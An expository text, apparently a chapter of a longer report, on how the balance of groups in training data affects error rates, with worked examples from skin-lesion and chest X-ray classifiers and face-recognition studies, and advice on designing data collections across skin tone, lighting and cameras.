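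The average error over the population rose sharply only when a group was scarce. This happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of CIFAR-4's training set, and when older patients made up less than 20% of ISIC's. Between these extremes, the average hardly changed, but the groups' own errors often changed considerably, as in the worked example. A developer can therefore choose from a wide range of allocations with little effect on the average error.

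Both reweighting methods helped most when one group was nearly absent and added little at the best allocation. Group DRO reduced group errors more than importance weighting did on the two image datasets. On the other three datasets, the researchers tested only importance weighting, which had little effect on two and made predictions of book ratings worse on the third.

The fitted scaling laws varied greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-4, the exponent $p$ was about 0.5 for both groups, and the other group's data made almost no difference. On ISIC, it was 0.20 for older patients, so halving the first term would take 32 times as much data. Photographs of older patients seemed to help the network with younger patients, but not the reverse. Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values, because quite different parameters can fit the same results.

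More data can also make a network worse, which the law does not account for. One study in the ISIC archive, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of 16,965 training images. Its images show only benign growths, and coloured dots make them easy to recognise. On images from the other studies, removing SONIC from the training data raised the network's score for telling malignant from benign growths from 0.890 to 0.905 (guessing scores 0.5). The network may have learned to associate features of SONIC's images with benign growths, or removing SONIC may have helped by changing the proportion of malignant cases.

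### When a group's share hardly matters

The scaling law describes how much a group's own data helps but does not explain why the benefit varies. Alloula, Jones and colleagues look for a way to predict this variation in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (first released in December 2025 and since revised). They used chest X-rays, the HAM10000 skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. They first trained a network on a random part of each dataset. For each attribute, such as sex or type of scanner, they then trained it further on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

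They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0 to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes, averaged over the two groups.

| Images | Attribute | Whole network retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
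| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Skin | Source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Skin | Place on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Skin | Age | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| Skin | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |

For the X-rays, a network trained further on men alone did almost as well on women as one trained further on women alone. But the first stage of training had included both sexes, so this does not show that a developer could leave women out altogether. Results for the skin images were more sensitive to both sex and age, at least when the whole network was retrained. Differences in how the images were made had the largest effects in both collections.

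Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more from additional data: the group was rare in the first stage of training, the network did badly on it at the start, or it had an unusual proportion of positive cases. None of these predicted the slopes consistently. For example, patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays were rare in the first stage, but a larger share of such images barely reduced the error on them. Initial accuracy was correlated with the change in error for the comments (0.93) and the X-rays (0.52), but hardly at all for the skin images (0.06).

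### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on how the network represents the groups. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and its last layer draws a boundary between the possible answers. Suppose malignant growths have similar representations on men and on women, and benign growths do too. A boundary learned from men will then also work for women. If the two sexes' representations are far apart, the network needs examples of both to draw the boundary correctly. The latent separation hypothesis is that a group's share of the training data matters more the further apart the groups' representations are for images with the same correct answer.

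In the coloured-digit experiment, for example, a network classified digits as odd or even, and half the digits were red and half green. The network did not use colour, so its representations of red and green digits overlapped, and changing the share of red digits hardly affected its accuracy. But it had to recognise the digits, so its representations of those below 5 and those 5 or above were more distinct. When either of these groups was missing from the further training, accuracy on that group fell sharply.

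The researchers measure separation with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For values sorted into bins, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares in each bin. If one group has 50%, 30% and 20% of its values in three bins and the other has 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3.

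They also prove a theorem about two classifiers that use the same fixed representation and whose training data differ only in the groups' shares. There are two groups and two possible answers. If the distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$ for each answer, then

$$|\text{Acc}_1(g) - \text{Acc}_2(g)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2|$$

where $\text{Acc}_1(g)$ is the first classifier's accuracy on group $g$ and $\text{Acc}_1$ is its overall accuracy, averaged equally over the two answers. The proof is short. If the groups' representations are that similar, each classifier's accuracy on a group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. The two classifiers' accuracies on the group can therefore differ by no more than their overall accuracies do, plus $\varepsilon$ for each classifier. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by one percentage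 point, changing the allocation can change a group's accuracy by at most 11 points.

The theorem proves only half of the hypothesis, because it guarantees that a group's share has little effect when separation is small, but not that it has a large effect when separation is large. The measurements also don't meet the theorem's requirements. Alloula and colleagues compute the distance for each number in the representation and average the results, which can miss differences in how the numbers combine. For the skin images, small samples exaggerated the distance, so even random groups were more than 0.25 apart, and the guarantee was too loose to be useful.

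In experiments, separation correlated with sensitivity to allocation on all three real-world datasets, including when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch. They also trained an X-ray network to keep groups' representations closer together, which reduced separation from 0.995 to 0.87 and the average accuracy slope from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the network may have become less sensitive partly because it had learned less about the disease.

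The most practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million medical images. Both are foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. In both models, groups defined by X-ray view or scanner were furthest apart, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As the researchers predicted, balancing the data mattered most for view and scanner, where it raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points. It had little effect for sex or race.

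This suggests that a team adapting a large model should check the balance of cameras in its data as carefully as the balance of subjects. The results are weak evidence about skin tone, because chest X-rays do not show it and the researchers did not test for it in the skin images. Face recognition also differs from these yes-or-no tasks because it has to tell apart people within the same group. The next section covers experiments that directly changed the training data for face recognition.

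### Using a pilot sample

A pilot sample is a small set of images that a team collects before deciding what to collect on a larger scale. If the team plans to adapt an existing network, it can first run that network on the pilot images and measure how far apart the groups are among images with the same correct answer. It should compare the result with random groups of the same sizes, since small samples exaggerate the distance. Attributes whose groups are clearly further apart than the random groups deserve priority. A distance near the random level is only a weak reason to spend less on balancing an attribute.

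The team can then train on part of the pilot data, then on all of it, and measure how much each group's error falls on people held out of both runs. Suppose a group's error is 14% with 250 of its subjects and 11% with 500. The table shows three versions of the scaling law that fit both results exactly. For simplicity, they leave out the term for other groups' data.

| Exponent $p$ | Error that remains, $\delta$ | Predicted error with 2,000 subjects | Predicted error with 20,000 subjects |
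|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

All three predict a worthwhile improvement from 2,000 subjects. They differ on whether 20,000 would be worth the cost, and the pilot results are not enough to decide this.

Rolf and colleagues encountered this problem when they simulated a pilot with 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books. They fitted the scaling law and used it to choose the share of history reviews in a larger training set. On average, this gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or the population's shares. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000. They later tried many shares for the larger set and found that 7% was best. Alloula and colleagues had similar trouble fitting the law to X-rays grouped by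 sex, where one parameter was estimated at 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

A team should use a pilot to decide which groups to recruit from next, and refit the scaling law after each round. If a group's error is still falling quickly, it is worth recruiting more of its members. If the error has levelled off well above that of other groups, the team should check the labels, lighting and cameras before recruiting more people.

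## What balanced training data changes in face recognition

Researchers can test whether unbalanced training data causes a performance gap by changing who is in the training set, keeping everything else the same and measuring the errors again. They have done this in face recognition for sex, race and beards.

### Varying the share of women

Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men, and most public training sets contain fewer women. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested whether this imbalance explains the accuracy gap. They made seven training sets from each of two collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. One was the full collection, and another had enough men removed to equalise the sexes. The other five had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, with the same number of people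 and images in each (about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images for MS1MV2).

They trained a ResNet-50 on each set with each of three loss functions, producing 42 networks. A loss function is the formula for the error that training reduces. Softmax loss falls as the network gets better at picking the right person out of everybody in the training set. Combined margin loss also requires the right person to score higher than anyone else by a clear margin. Triplet loss uses three images at a time and trains the network to represent two images of one person as similar and an image of someone else as different.

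The table gives results for MS1MV2 with the combined margin loss, the most accurate pairing. The figures are false non-match rates on the MORPH mugshots at a false match rate of 0.001%.

| Women in the training set | White men | White women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
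| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |

When the training set was 50% women, white women still had 3.4 times the error rate of white men, and African American women had 5.6 times that of African American men. With this pairing, the gap was smallest at 75% women on all four test sets. (The paper's abstract reports that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its results and conclusion show that a mostly female one does.) For white people, the gap narrowed mainly because men's error rate rose. Going from 50% to 75% women raised it by 0.65 percentage points and lowered white women's by 0.12.

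Including some members of a group made a much larger difference. Replacing a quarter of an all-female training set with men cut white men's error from 9.09% to 1.41%, and replacing a quarter of an all-male set with women cut white women's error from 5.06% to 3.49%. Further replacements helped less, as the scaling law would predict.

Albiero and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the small differences are probably noise, but the broad pattern held across the 24 combinations of loss function, collection and test set. Men did best with an all-male training set in 20 combinations, while women did best with an all-female set in only 6.

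Balancing MS1MV2 by removing men also discarded about a third of its images, and with the combined margin loss it raised white women's error from 0.61% to 0.91%. But with the softmax loss, removing men improved results for both sexes, and white women's error fell from 16.93% to 11.58%. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one training method will hold for another.

### Training sets balanced by race

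*Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training data as a major driver of racial bias. According to the paper, East Asia and India have 44% of the world's population but supply only 8% of the data in commonly used training sets. The paper introduces two alternative training sets. BUPT-GlobalFace has two million images of 38,000 celebrities, in roughly the same racial proportions as the world's population. BUPT-BalancedFace has 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, with about 7,000 people in each of four groups: African, Asian, Indian and white (labelled "Caucasian"). Neither includes anybody from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set with the same four groups.

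Training on equal numbers of people from each racial group still leaves a large gap in error rates on the RFW benchmark. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on BUPT-BalancedFace got 6.6% of African face pairs wrong, 5.8% of Asian pairs, 5.1% of Indian pairs and 3.3% of white pairs.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same network design on both BUPT collections. They applied one threshold to everybody and measured inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient,

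$$G = \frac{D}{D-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2D^2\,\bar{e}}$$

where $D$ is the number of groups, $e_i$ is the error rate of group $i$ and $\bar{e}$ is the average of those rates. The coefficient is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. If three groups have an error rate of 1% and a fourth has 3%, it is 0.33. The table also includes results on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), a test set with equal numbers by ethnicity and sex.

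| Test set | Training set | Genuine pairs accepted | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | BalancedFace | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW | GlobalFace | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| BFW | BalancedFace | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW | GlobalFace | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Models trained on GlobalFace, the unbalanced collection, showed less inequality in false non-matches on both test sets than models trained on BalancedFace. On BFW, they showed almost twice as much inequality in false matches, the errors that also differ most between groups in NIST's tests. GlobalFace has 10,000 more people than BalancedFace, so these differences aren't due to balance alone.

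The false-match scores on RFW deserve little weight. All the scores that Linghu and colleagues report for it are very close to an odd number divided by 33, which is what the formula gives if the whole test produced only 11 false matches. With that few, moving one false match to another group would typically change the score by 0.06 or more.

A skewed training set can also give a smaller gap than a balanced one. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found less bias after training on African faces alone, or on mixes with extra African faces, than after training on a balanced set. This makes sense if African faces otherwise have the highest error, since they would then gain the most from extra data. But a gap can also shrink because other groups do worse, as happened with white men in the experiment on sex.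 A smaller gap alone therefore doesn't show that the network improved on African faces.

Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding images of people already in the training set, rather than images of new people, could raise accuracy for all groups. This differs from the activity-recognition result in the first section, where recruiting more people greatly reduced the error. One possible reason is that a face network has to learn how a person's appearance varies between photographs, which requires several images of each person.

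### Hair, beards and skin tone

If balancing the training data across groups does not equalize their error rates, other differences between the groups may be responsible. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews how researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology tested several possible causes.

One possible explanation for women's higher false non-match rate is that less of the face is visible in their images. In mugshots, the face fills 25% to 45% of most women's images and 45% to 70% of most men's, partly because women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face. Albiero's group hid the parts of every image that seldom show a woman's face, then paired each woman's image with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. Women's false non-match rate became equal to men's or slightly lower,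 for both white and African American people. The researchers did not retrain the network, which had been trained on a mostly male collection, so a shortage of women in the training data was probably not the main cause of the original gap.

Women still had more false matches. The review attributes this to women's faces being inherently more alike, citing a clustering program that merged women's feature vectors sooner than men's. But those vectors came from the same network, which may have learned fewer of the details that distinguish women from one another. Women's genuine and impostor scores were also closer together than men's after training on equal numbers of both sexes, which supports the review's explanation. Matching men and women on facial proportions made no noticeable difference.

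Visible area explains less of the gap between men's and women's genuine scores in ordinary web photographs. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that matching visible area reduced the gap by only 24% on average and hardly changed it for Indian people. The gap grew again when they also removed men with facial hair. For Black and Indian people, it became larger than it had been before any matching, presumably because beards had been lowering men's scores.

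Beards allow an unusually well-controlled test of balanced training, because the same man can appear with and without one. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) ran this test in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, using 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photographs each. They trained each network on 12 images of each man and the same 60,000 images of women, changing only how many of the men's images showed a beard. The table gives the d-prime between genuine and impostor scores, averaged over five training runs.

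| Men's training images | White: both clean-shaven | White: one bearded | White: both bearded | African American: both clean-shaven | African American: one bearded | African American: both bearded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Half bearded | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 | 5.18 | 5.36 | 6.00 |
| All bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 | 5.12 | 5.19 | 5.91 |

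The even mix was the best or nearly the best for every kind of pair, but it didn't make them equally easy. For white men, the difference in d-prime between the best and worst kinds was 0.65, compared with 0.60 after training on clean-shaven images only. A network trained on 12 million images had larger differences, with a d-prime of 7.95 for white men with a beard in one picture and 11.01 for African American men with beards in both. At d-prime values this high, though, both groups may have very few errors.

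When trained on the even mix, the network told white men apart better when both pictures showed clean-shaven faces, and African American men better when one or both showed a beard. The share of bearded men in a test set can therefore determine which race seems easier to recognise.

Skin tone is a common explanation for the higher false match rate among Black people. K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this explanation on images of African American men in the MORPH dataset, in experiments described in the review. They selected pairs of images of different men with similarity scores just above the threshold for a false match rate of one in 10,000, and other pairs with scores near the middle of the distribution. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs. Three people rated each face from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and the ratings were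 distributed almost identically in the two sets, for two different networks. In a second experiment, the researchers corrected each image's colour using the grey background and again found no clear difference.

Hardly any faces were rated I or II, so the test mainly compared medium skin with dark skin. It also covered only false matches, whereas under-exposure of dark skin mainly causes false non-matches. The result doesn't rule out a shortage of African faces in the training data, which could raise similarity scores between different African people whatever their skin tone.

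### What equal counts leave unequal

Developers usually call a dataset balanced if every group has the same number of people and images. In a test set for comparing pairs, these numbers hardly matter. Wu and Bowyer got almost the same score distributions from 50 people with 25 images each as from 200 people with 15 each. Head pose, brightness, image quality and wrong identity labels can all change the scores, but RFW, BFW and a similar test set called DemogPairs don't control for any of them.

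Wu and Bowyer built a test set, BA-test, from VGGFace2 images with a nearly frontal pose, moderate brightness and good quality. They also removed images that seemed to show the wrong person. Because BFW also comes from VGGFace2, they compared BA-test with BFW and with a random sample of VGGFace2 the same size as BA-test. The table gives each group's false match rate as a multiple of the rate for white men in the same test set.

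| Test images | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women | Indian men | Indian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 8 | 16 | 36 | 23 | 53 | 32 | 33 |
| Random sample of VGGFace2 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 31 | 14 | 27 | 17 | 27 |
| BA-test | 2.4 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 25 |

Every group had a smaller ratio on BA-test than on BFW, though the ratio for Black women hardly fell. Most of the difference was already present in the random sample, so BFW seems to be an unusual selection, and controlling the images accounts for only part of the change.

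Even when a training set has the same number of people in each group, some people's images may contribute more than others'. Neto and colleagues trained a classifier to predict BUPT-BalancedFace's four ethnicity labels and used its confidence to score how typical each person was of their own label. They propose using these scores as continuous ethnicity labels instead of giving each person a single category. As a test, they removed half of the 7,000 people in one group at a time and retrained the face network. The table gives the error on the group that lost people.

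| Group | Everybody kept | Random half kept | Least typical half kept | Most typical half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 6.62% | 8.08% | 10.05% | 7.22% |
| Asian | 5.78% | 7.05% | 7.00% | 7.00% |
| Indian | 5.12% | 5.98% | 6.22% | 5.32% |
| White | 3.33% | 4.40% | 4.30% | 4.23% |

Removing a random half of a group's people from the training data raised that group's error by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points and the other groups' errors by at most 0.6 points. Which half remained mattered a great deal for African faces but hardly at all for Asian and white faces.

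Neto and colleagues then tried to balance the scores instead of the counts, by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average. After one version removed 3,500 people, the error on African faces fell from 6.62% to 6.02%, the error on white faces rose from 3.33% to 3.82%, and average accuracy did not change. Removing 3,500 people at random raised the error for both groups.

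Some of this advantage may come from the number of images. This version of the score adds up a person's images, so selecting people by score favours those with many photographs and probably kept more images than random removal did. The scores also depend on the dataset's labels. A low score may mean that the label is wrong, or that the person has mixed ancestry or an appearance that is unusual for the group. Many users of a real product will fit that last description, and a test set sorted into the same four categories may not show how well the network works for them.

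### Contrastive training and synthetic faces

Two studies from 2026 tried to reduce racial gaps in other ways. Linghu and colleagues changed the loss function. ArcFace, their starting point, compares each training image with a learned centre for each person, but a system in use compares two images directly. Their method, DeSCon, adds a contrastive loss that does the same during training. For an image $a$, it is

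$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s \cos(a,p)}}{\sum_{x \in P \cup N} e^{s \cos(a,x)}}$$

where $P$ contains other images of the same person, $N$ contains images of strangers, $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors and $s$ is 64. The loss falls as images of the same person become more similar and strangers become less so. Because of the exponential, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 counts about 600 times as much as one with 0.4. Training therefore concentrates on the strangers most likely to cause a false match. In the version that Linghu and colleagues recommend, $N$ contains only the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group.

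On BFW, with GlobalFace as the training data, this version reduced inequality in false matches from 0.82 to 0.66, with almost no change in the share of genuine pairs accepted. With BalancedFace, it reduced inequality from 0.44 to 0.42 for a 50-layer network and from 0.64 to 0.34 for a 100-layer one. The drop from 0.44 to 0.42 could be noise, since Linghu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Without the new loss, false matches were more unevenly distributed for the 100-layer network than for the 50-layer one (0.64 against 0.44), although both were trained on the same balanced images.

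Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated a balanced set of synthetic faces. One model produces a feature vector for a requested age, sex and race, and a second turns the vector into images of a face. They trained a recognition network on 500,000 such images of 10,000 invented people and compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic collections, HyperFace and Vec2Face. The ratio in the table is the highest false non-match rate of any racial group divided by the overall false non-match rate, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Both columns are averages over five standard tests.

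| Training set | Worst group's ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 76.4% |
| HyperFace | 1.28 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 93.5% |

SynthFaces gave the smallest racial gap but by far the lowest accuracy, on tests where guessing would score about 50%. High error rates also limit how large the ratio can be. On CPLFW, which tests faces in different poses, the SynthFaces network was 67.9% accurate. If half the pairs are genuine and no other threshold would do better, the network must reject at least 64% of genuine pairs at the strict threshold. No group's error rate can exceed 100%, so no group's ratio could exceed 1.56. The worst-off group might still have fewer errors with the Vec2Face network.

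Karpukhin and colleagues say accuracy was low because the network was at an earlier stage of training, so it may improve. The comparison does not isolate the effect of balance, because the three training sets came from different generators. Equal numbers of invented people also don't guarantee equal variety. The model that produces the feature vectors learned from about 50,000 real faces, and the people it produced for groups that were rare in that data tended to look too much alike. Karpukhin and colleagues filtered out many of these near-duplicates.

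### How far training data are responsible

Most of these results are compatible with the view that training data is a main cause of the gaps. Under the scaling law, equal numbers of training images give equal errors only if every group is equally hard to learn and has the same irreducible error. If hair hides part of many women's faces, a network may need more images of women than of men to reach the same error, and part of the gap may remain however many images are added. Linghu and colleagues call imbalance one cause of bias but report that balance alone does not remove it.

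There is strong evidence that including a group in the training data improves face recognition for its members. Training on women alone produced 12 times as many false non-matches for white men as training on an even mix. Recognition also got worse for each racial group in BUPT-BalancedFace when half of that group's people were left out of training. NIST's results for Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces indirectly support the same conclusion.

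There is little evidence that training on equal numbers of faces from each group produces equal error rates. Albiero and colleagues trained networks on data balanced between men and women, and the networks were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. Training on equal numbers by race still left the error rate on the RFW benchmark twice as high for African faces as for white faces.

False matches are a partial exception. On BFW, training on the balanced collection led to about half as much inequality in false matches as training on the unbalanced one, but the collections also differed in size. A better test would vary only the racial mix and keep the numbers of people and images fixed. It would also count false matches at one threshold for everybody, using enough pairs of images of different people that the result does not depend on a handful of errors.

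## Planning a collection of people, rooms and cameras

A team that records its own subjects can control what web collections leave to chance, such as which groups appear in dim light or in front of a poor camera. The team must plan this before recording starts, because later analysis cannot separate two factors that always varied together.

### Choosing what to vary

The plan starts with a description of who will use the model, where and on which devices. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recommends writing a purpose statement before collecting any data. The statement covers why the team wants the data, what the dataset should contain, who may use it and for what. A team that writes the statement after collection can adjust the purpose to fit the data it has. The paper's advice is for datasets that test fairness, but it suits training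 sets just as well.

The team then chooses the factors to vary. A factor belongs in the design if users will differ in it and it is likely to affect the error. For a gaze tracker on laptops and phones, the height of the camera qualifies and the colour of the desk probably doesn't. A design might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Skin tone | Six bands of measured lightness |
| Lighting | Bright and even, dim, window behind the person, yellow lamp to one side |
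| Camera | New phone, old phone, laptop webcam |
| Camera position | Below, at and above eye level |

This makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216 combinations. One person can sit under every light and in front of every camera, so only skin tone has to differ between people. If everyone records all 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 room and camera conditions, 20 people per skin-tone band, or 120 in total, produce 4,320 recordings. Using 20 different people for each combination would require 4,320 people for the same number of recordings. This design is crossed, meaning that every level of one factor occurs with every level of the others.

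Recording the same people throughout also makes comparisons between rooms and cameras more precise. Suppose a gaze model's average error differs between people with a standard deviation of 2°, and repeated recordings of one person vary with a standard deviation of 1°. If the same 120 people sit in a bright room and a dim one, the differences between people cancel, and the estimated difference between the rooms has a standard error of √(2 × 1²/120) = 0.13°. With a different 120 people in each room, it would be √(2 × (2² + 1²)/120) = 0.29°.

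Comparisons between skin tones don't benefit in this way. Averaging a person's 36 recordings removes most of the 1° variation between recordings but none of the 2° variation between people, so the standard error of the difference between two bands of 20 people is √(2 × (2² + 1²/36)/20) = 0.63°. The team could easily miss a true gap of 1°. Doubling the recordings per person would barely reduce this error, but recruiting 80 people per band would halve it.

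The 120 people are also a small sample of faces for training. A sensible compromise is to record them under all 36 conditions, and to record several hundred more people under a few randomly chosen conditions each. With random assignment, skin tone will correlate with lighting or camera only by chance.

### Confounding by site

The choice of recording sites often undermines such a plan. Suppose a company records only light-skinned people in Helsinki, on camera 1, and only dark-skinned people in Accra, on camera 2. Its model has an error of 4% on the Helsinki recordings and 10% on the Accra ones. The table shows three explanations that fit both results, and what each predicts for the two combinations the company didn't record.

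| What causes the gap | Light skin, camera 1 | Dark skin, camera 1 | Light skin, camera 2 | Dark skin, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone only | 4% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Camera only | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Both equally | 4% | 7% | 7% | 10% |

The recordings don't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, the company should consider recruiting more dark-skinned people or improving the light on their faces. If the second is right, the company should work on camera 2.

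Recording a few people from each group at both sites helps only a little. Suppose Helsinki records 90 light-skinned people and 10 dark-skinned people, Accra does the reverse, and error depends only on the camera, at 4% in Helsinki and 10% in Accra. The average error is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6% for light-skinned people and 9.4% for dark-skinned people, a gap of 4.8 percentage points caused entirely by the cameras. Comparing the groups within each site correctly shows no gap, but each comparison relies on only 10 people from one of the groups. The 200 subjects therefore give no more precision than 72 would if both sites had recruited the two groups equally.

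Confounding can also teach the model a false association. If dark skin appears only in images from camera 2, the model can treat that camera's noise or colour as a sign of dark skin, and it has no examples of dark skin from camera 1 to learn from.

The remedy is to send every camera to every site and recruit people from every skin-tone band there. A site that can't find people in some bands should still use all the cameras. Skin tone then wouldn't vary with the camera, though it could still vary with the site's staff, furniture and daylight.

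### Recruiting, recording and checking

Colorimeter readings are the best basis for the bands. If the range of lightness that Vemury and Sirotin measured were split into six equal bands, each would cover about seven units. Equal numbers of people per band are a convenient start, but the best shares depend on the scaling law described earlier. Each band also needs a mix of ages, sexes and ancestries. If the darkest band consists of students and the lightest of pensioners, the team can't separate the effects of skin tone and age. Andrews and colleagues advise asking people to describe themselves, because a wrong guess about their race or gender can distress them.

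Staff can mount the three cameras side by side and record with all of them at once, so that each person's 36 recordings need only 12 takes. They should vary the order of the takes from person to person, or tiredness will always affect the recordings made under the same lighting. A grey card in the picture gives a reference for later colour correction.

For each recording, the team should log:

- a code for the subject, stored apart from the name
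- the site, room, lamp settings and light level at the face
- the camera's model, software version, focal length, exposure time, gain and white balance
- the camera's distance, height and angle
- the date, the operator and the version of the consent form.

Andrews and colleagues point out that dates, times and locations attached to images can disclose private information, so the team should remove what it doesn't need before sharing any files.

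Checking coverage means counting people, not images, in each of the 216 combinations, both before and after any quality filter. If a team used the kiosk study's old face detector to discard "bad" recordings made under similar conditions, it could lose about five of the 20 people in its darkest band, and the final dataset would not show why they were missing.

### Holding out people, rooms and cameras

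A subject-disjoint split tests the model on new people but not on new rooms or cameras, so the team has to hold out whole rooms and cameras too. Suppose each of the four lighting set-ups is in a different room, and the team holds out four people from each band (24 in total), one room and one camera.

| Use | People | Rooms | Cameras | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 96 | 3 | 2 | 1,728 |
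| Test: new people | 24 | The same 3 | The same 2 | 432 |
| Test: new people and room | 24 | 1 new | The same 2 | 144 |
| Test: new people and camera | 24 | The same 3 | 1 new | 216 |
| Test: new people, room and camera | 24 | 1 new | 1 new | 72 |

If the error is 5% for new people, 6% when the room is also new and 12% when the camera is also new, adding more kinds of camera would probably help more than adding more rooms. But a single held-out camera may be unusually good or bad, so the team should repeat the test with each room and camera held out in turn.

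Another 1,728 recordings have to be left out of training. They show the 96 training subjects in the held-out room or on the held-out camera, so training on them would expose the model to that room or camera before testing. The team can train a final model on everything once it has finished testing, but it will then have no unused data for checking that model.

### Collections for products

Companies seldom publish designs this detailed. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes the data behind Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. Apple used over a billion images, including infrared and depth images collected in studies with participants' informed consent. It worked with people from around the world to represent different sexes, ages and ethnicities, and extended the studies "as needed" to make Face ID accurate for diverse users. Apple gave the same account in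 a letter to Senator Al Franken (MacRumors, 2017).

Extending a collection where results are poor makes sense. But a billion images could come from a fairly small number of people, and Apple's wording doesn't make clear how many of the images came from the studies.

Google has hired photographers to fill gaps in its image data. In *Why inclusive sets of images help us make better products*, Google describes working with TONL, a stock photography company, to obtain thousands of images of people from marginalised groups, including people with darker skin and people with disabilities. It later commissioned pictures of people with chronic conditions. Product teams use the images to look for fairness problems in their models. Google also retrained some older models on more inclusive data and credits such data for Real Tone, the Pixel phone's processing of skin tones. It gives no error rates from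 before and after these changes. Its collection for measuring heart rate, covered earlier, is much better documented.

### Diversity in Faces

IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in January 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team started with a public list of 100 million Flickr photographs and kept those with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photograph under certain conditions. They then removed greyscale and blurred pictures, small faces, faces turned away from the camera and any face on which their software failed. About a million faces remained, and programs measured each one in ten ways, including its proportions, symmetry and skin colour.

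Despite the dataset's name, Merler and colleagues did not select photographs for diversity or seek out people whom other collections lacked. They expected the faces to follow the mix of people on Flickr and acknowledged that the result was not completely balanced. They offered new ways of describing faces, but estimated skin colour with the individual typology angle, which is unreliable in uncontrolled photographs.

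Price (2019), in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*, reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had expressly agreed to IBM's use of the photos. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, analysed a sample of the pictures and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to send links to them, and IBM did not reveal whose pictures it had used.

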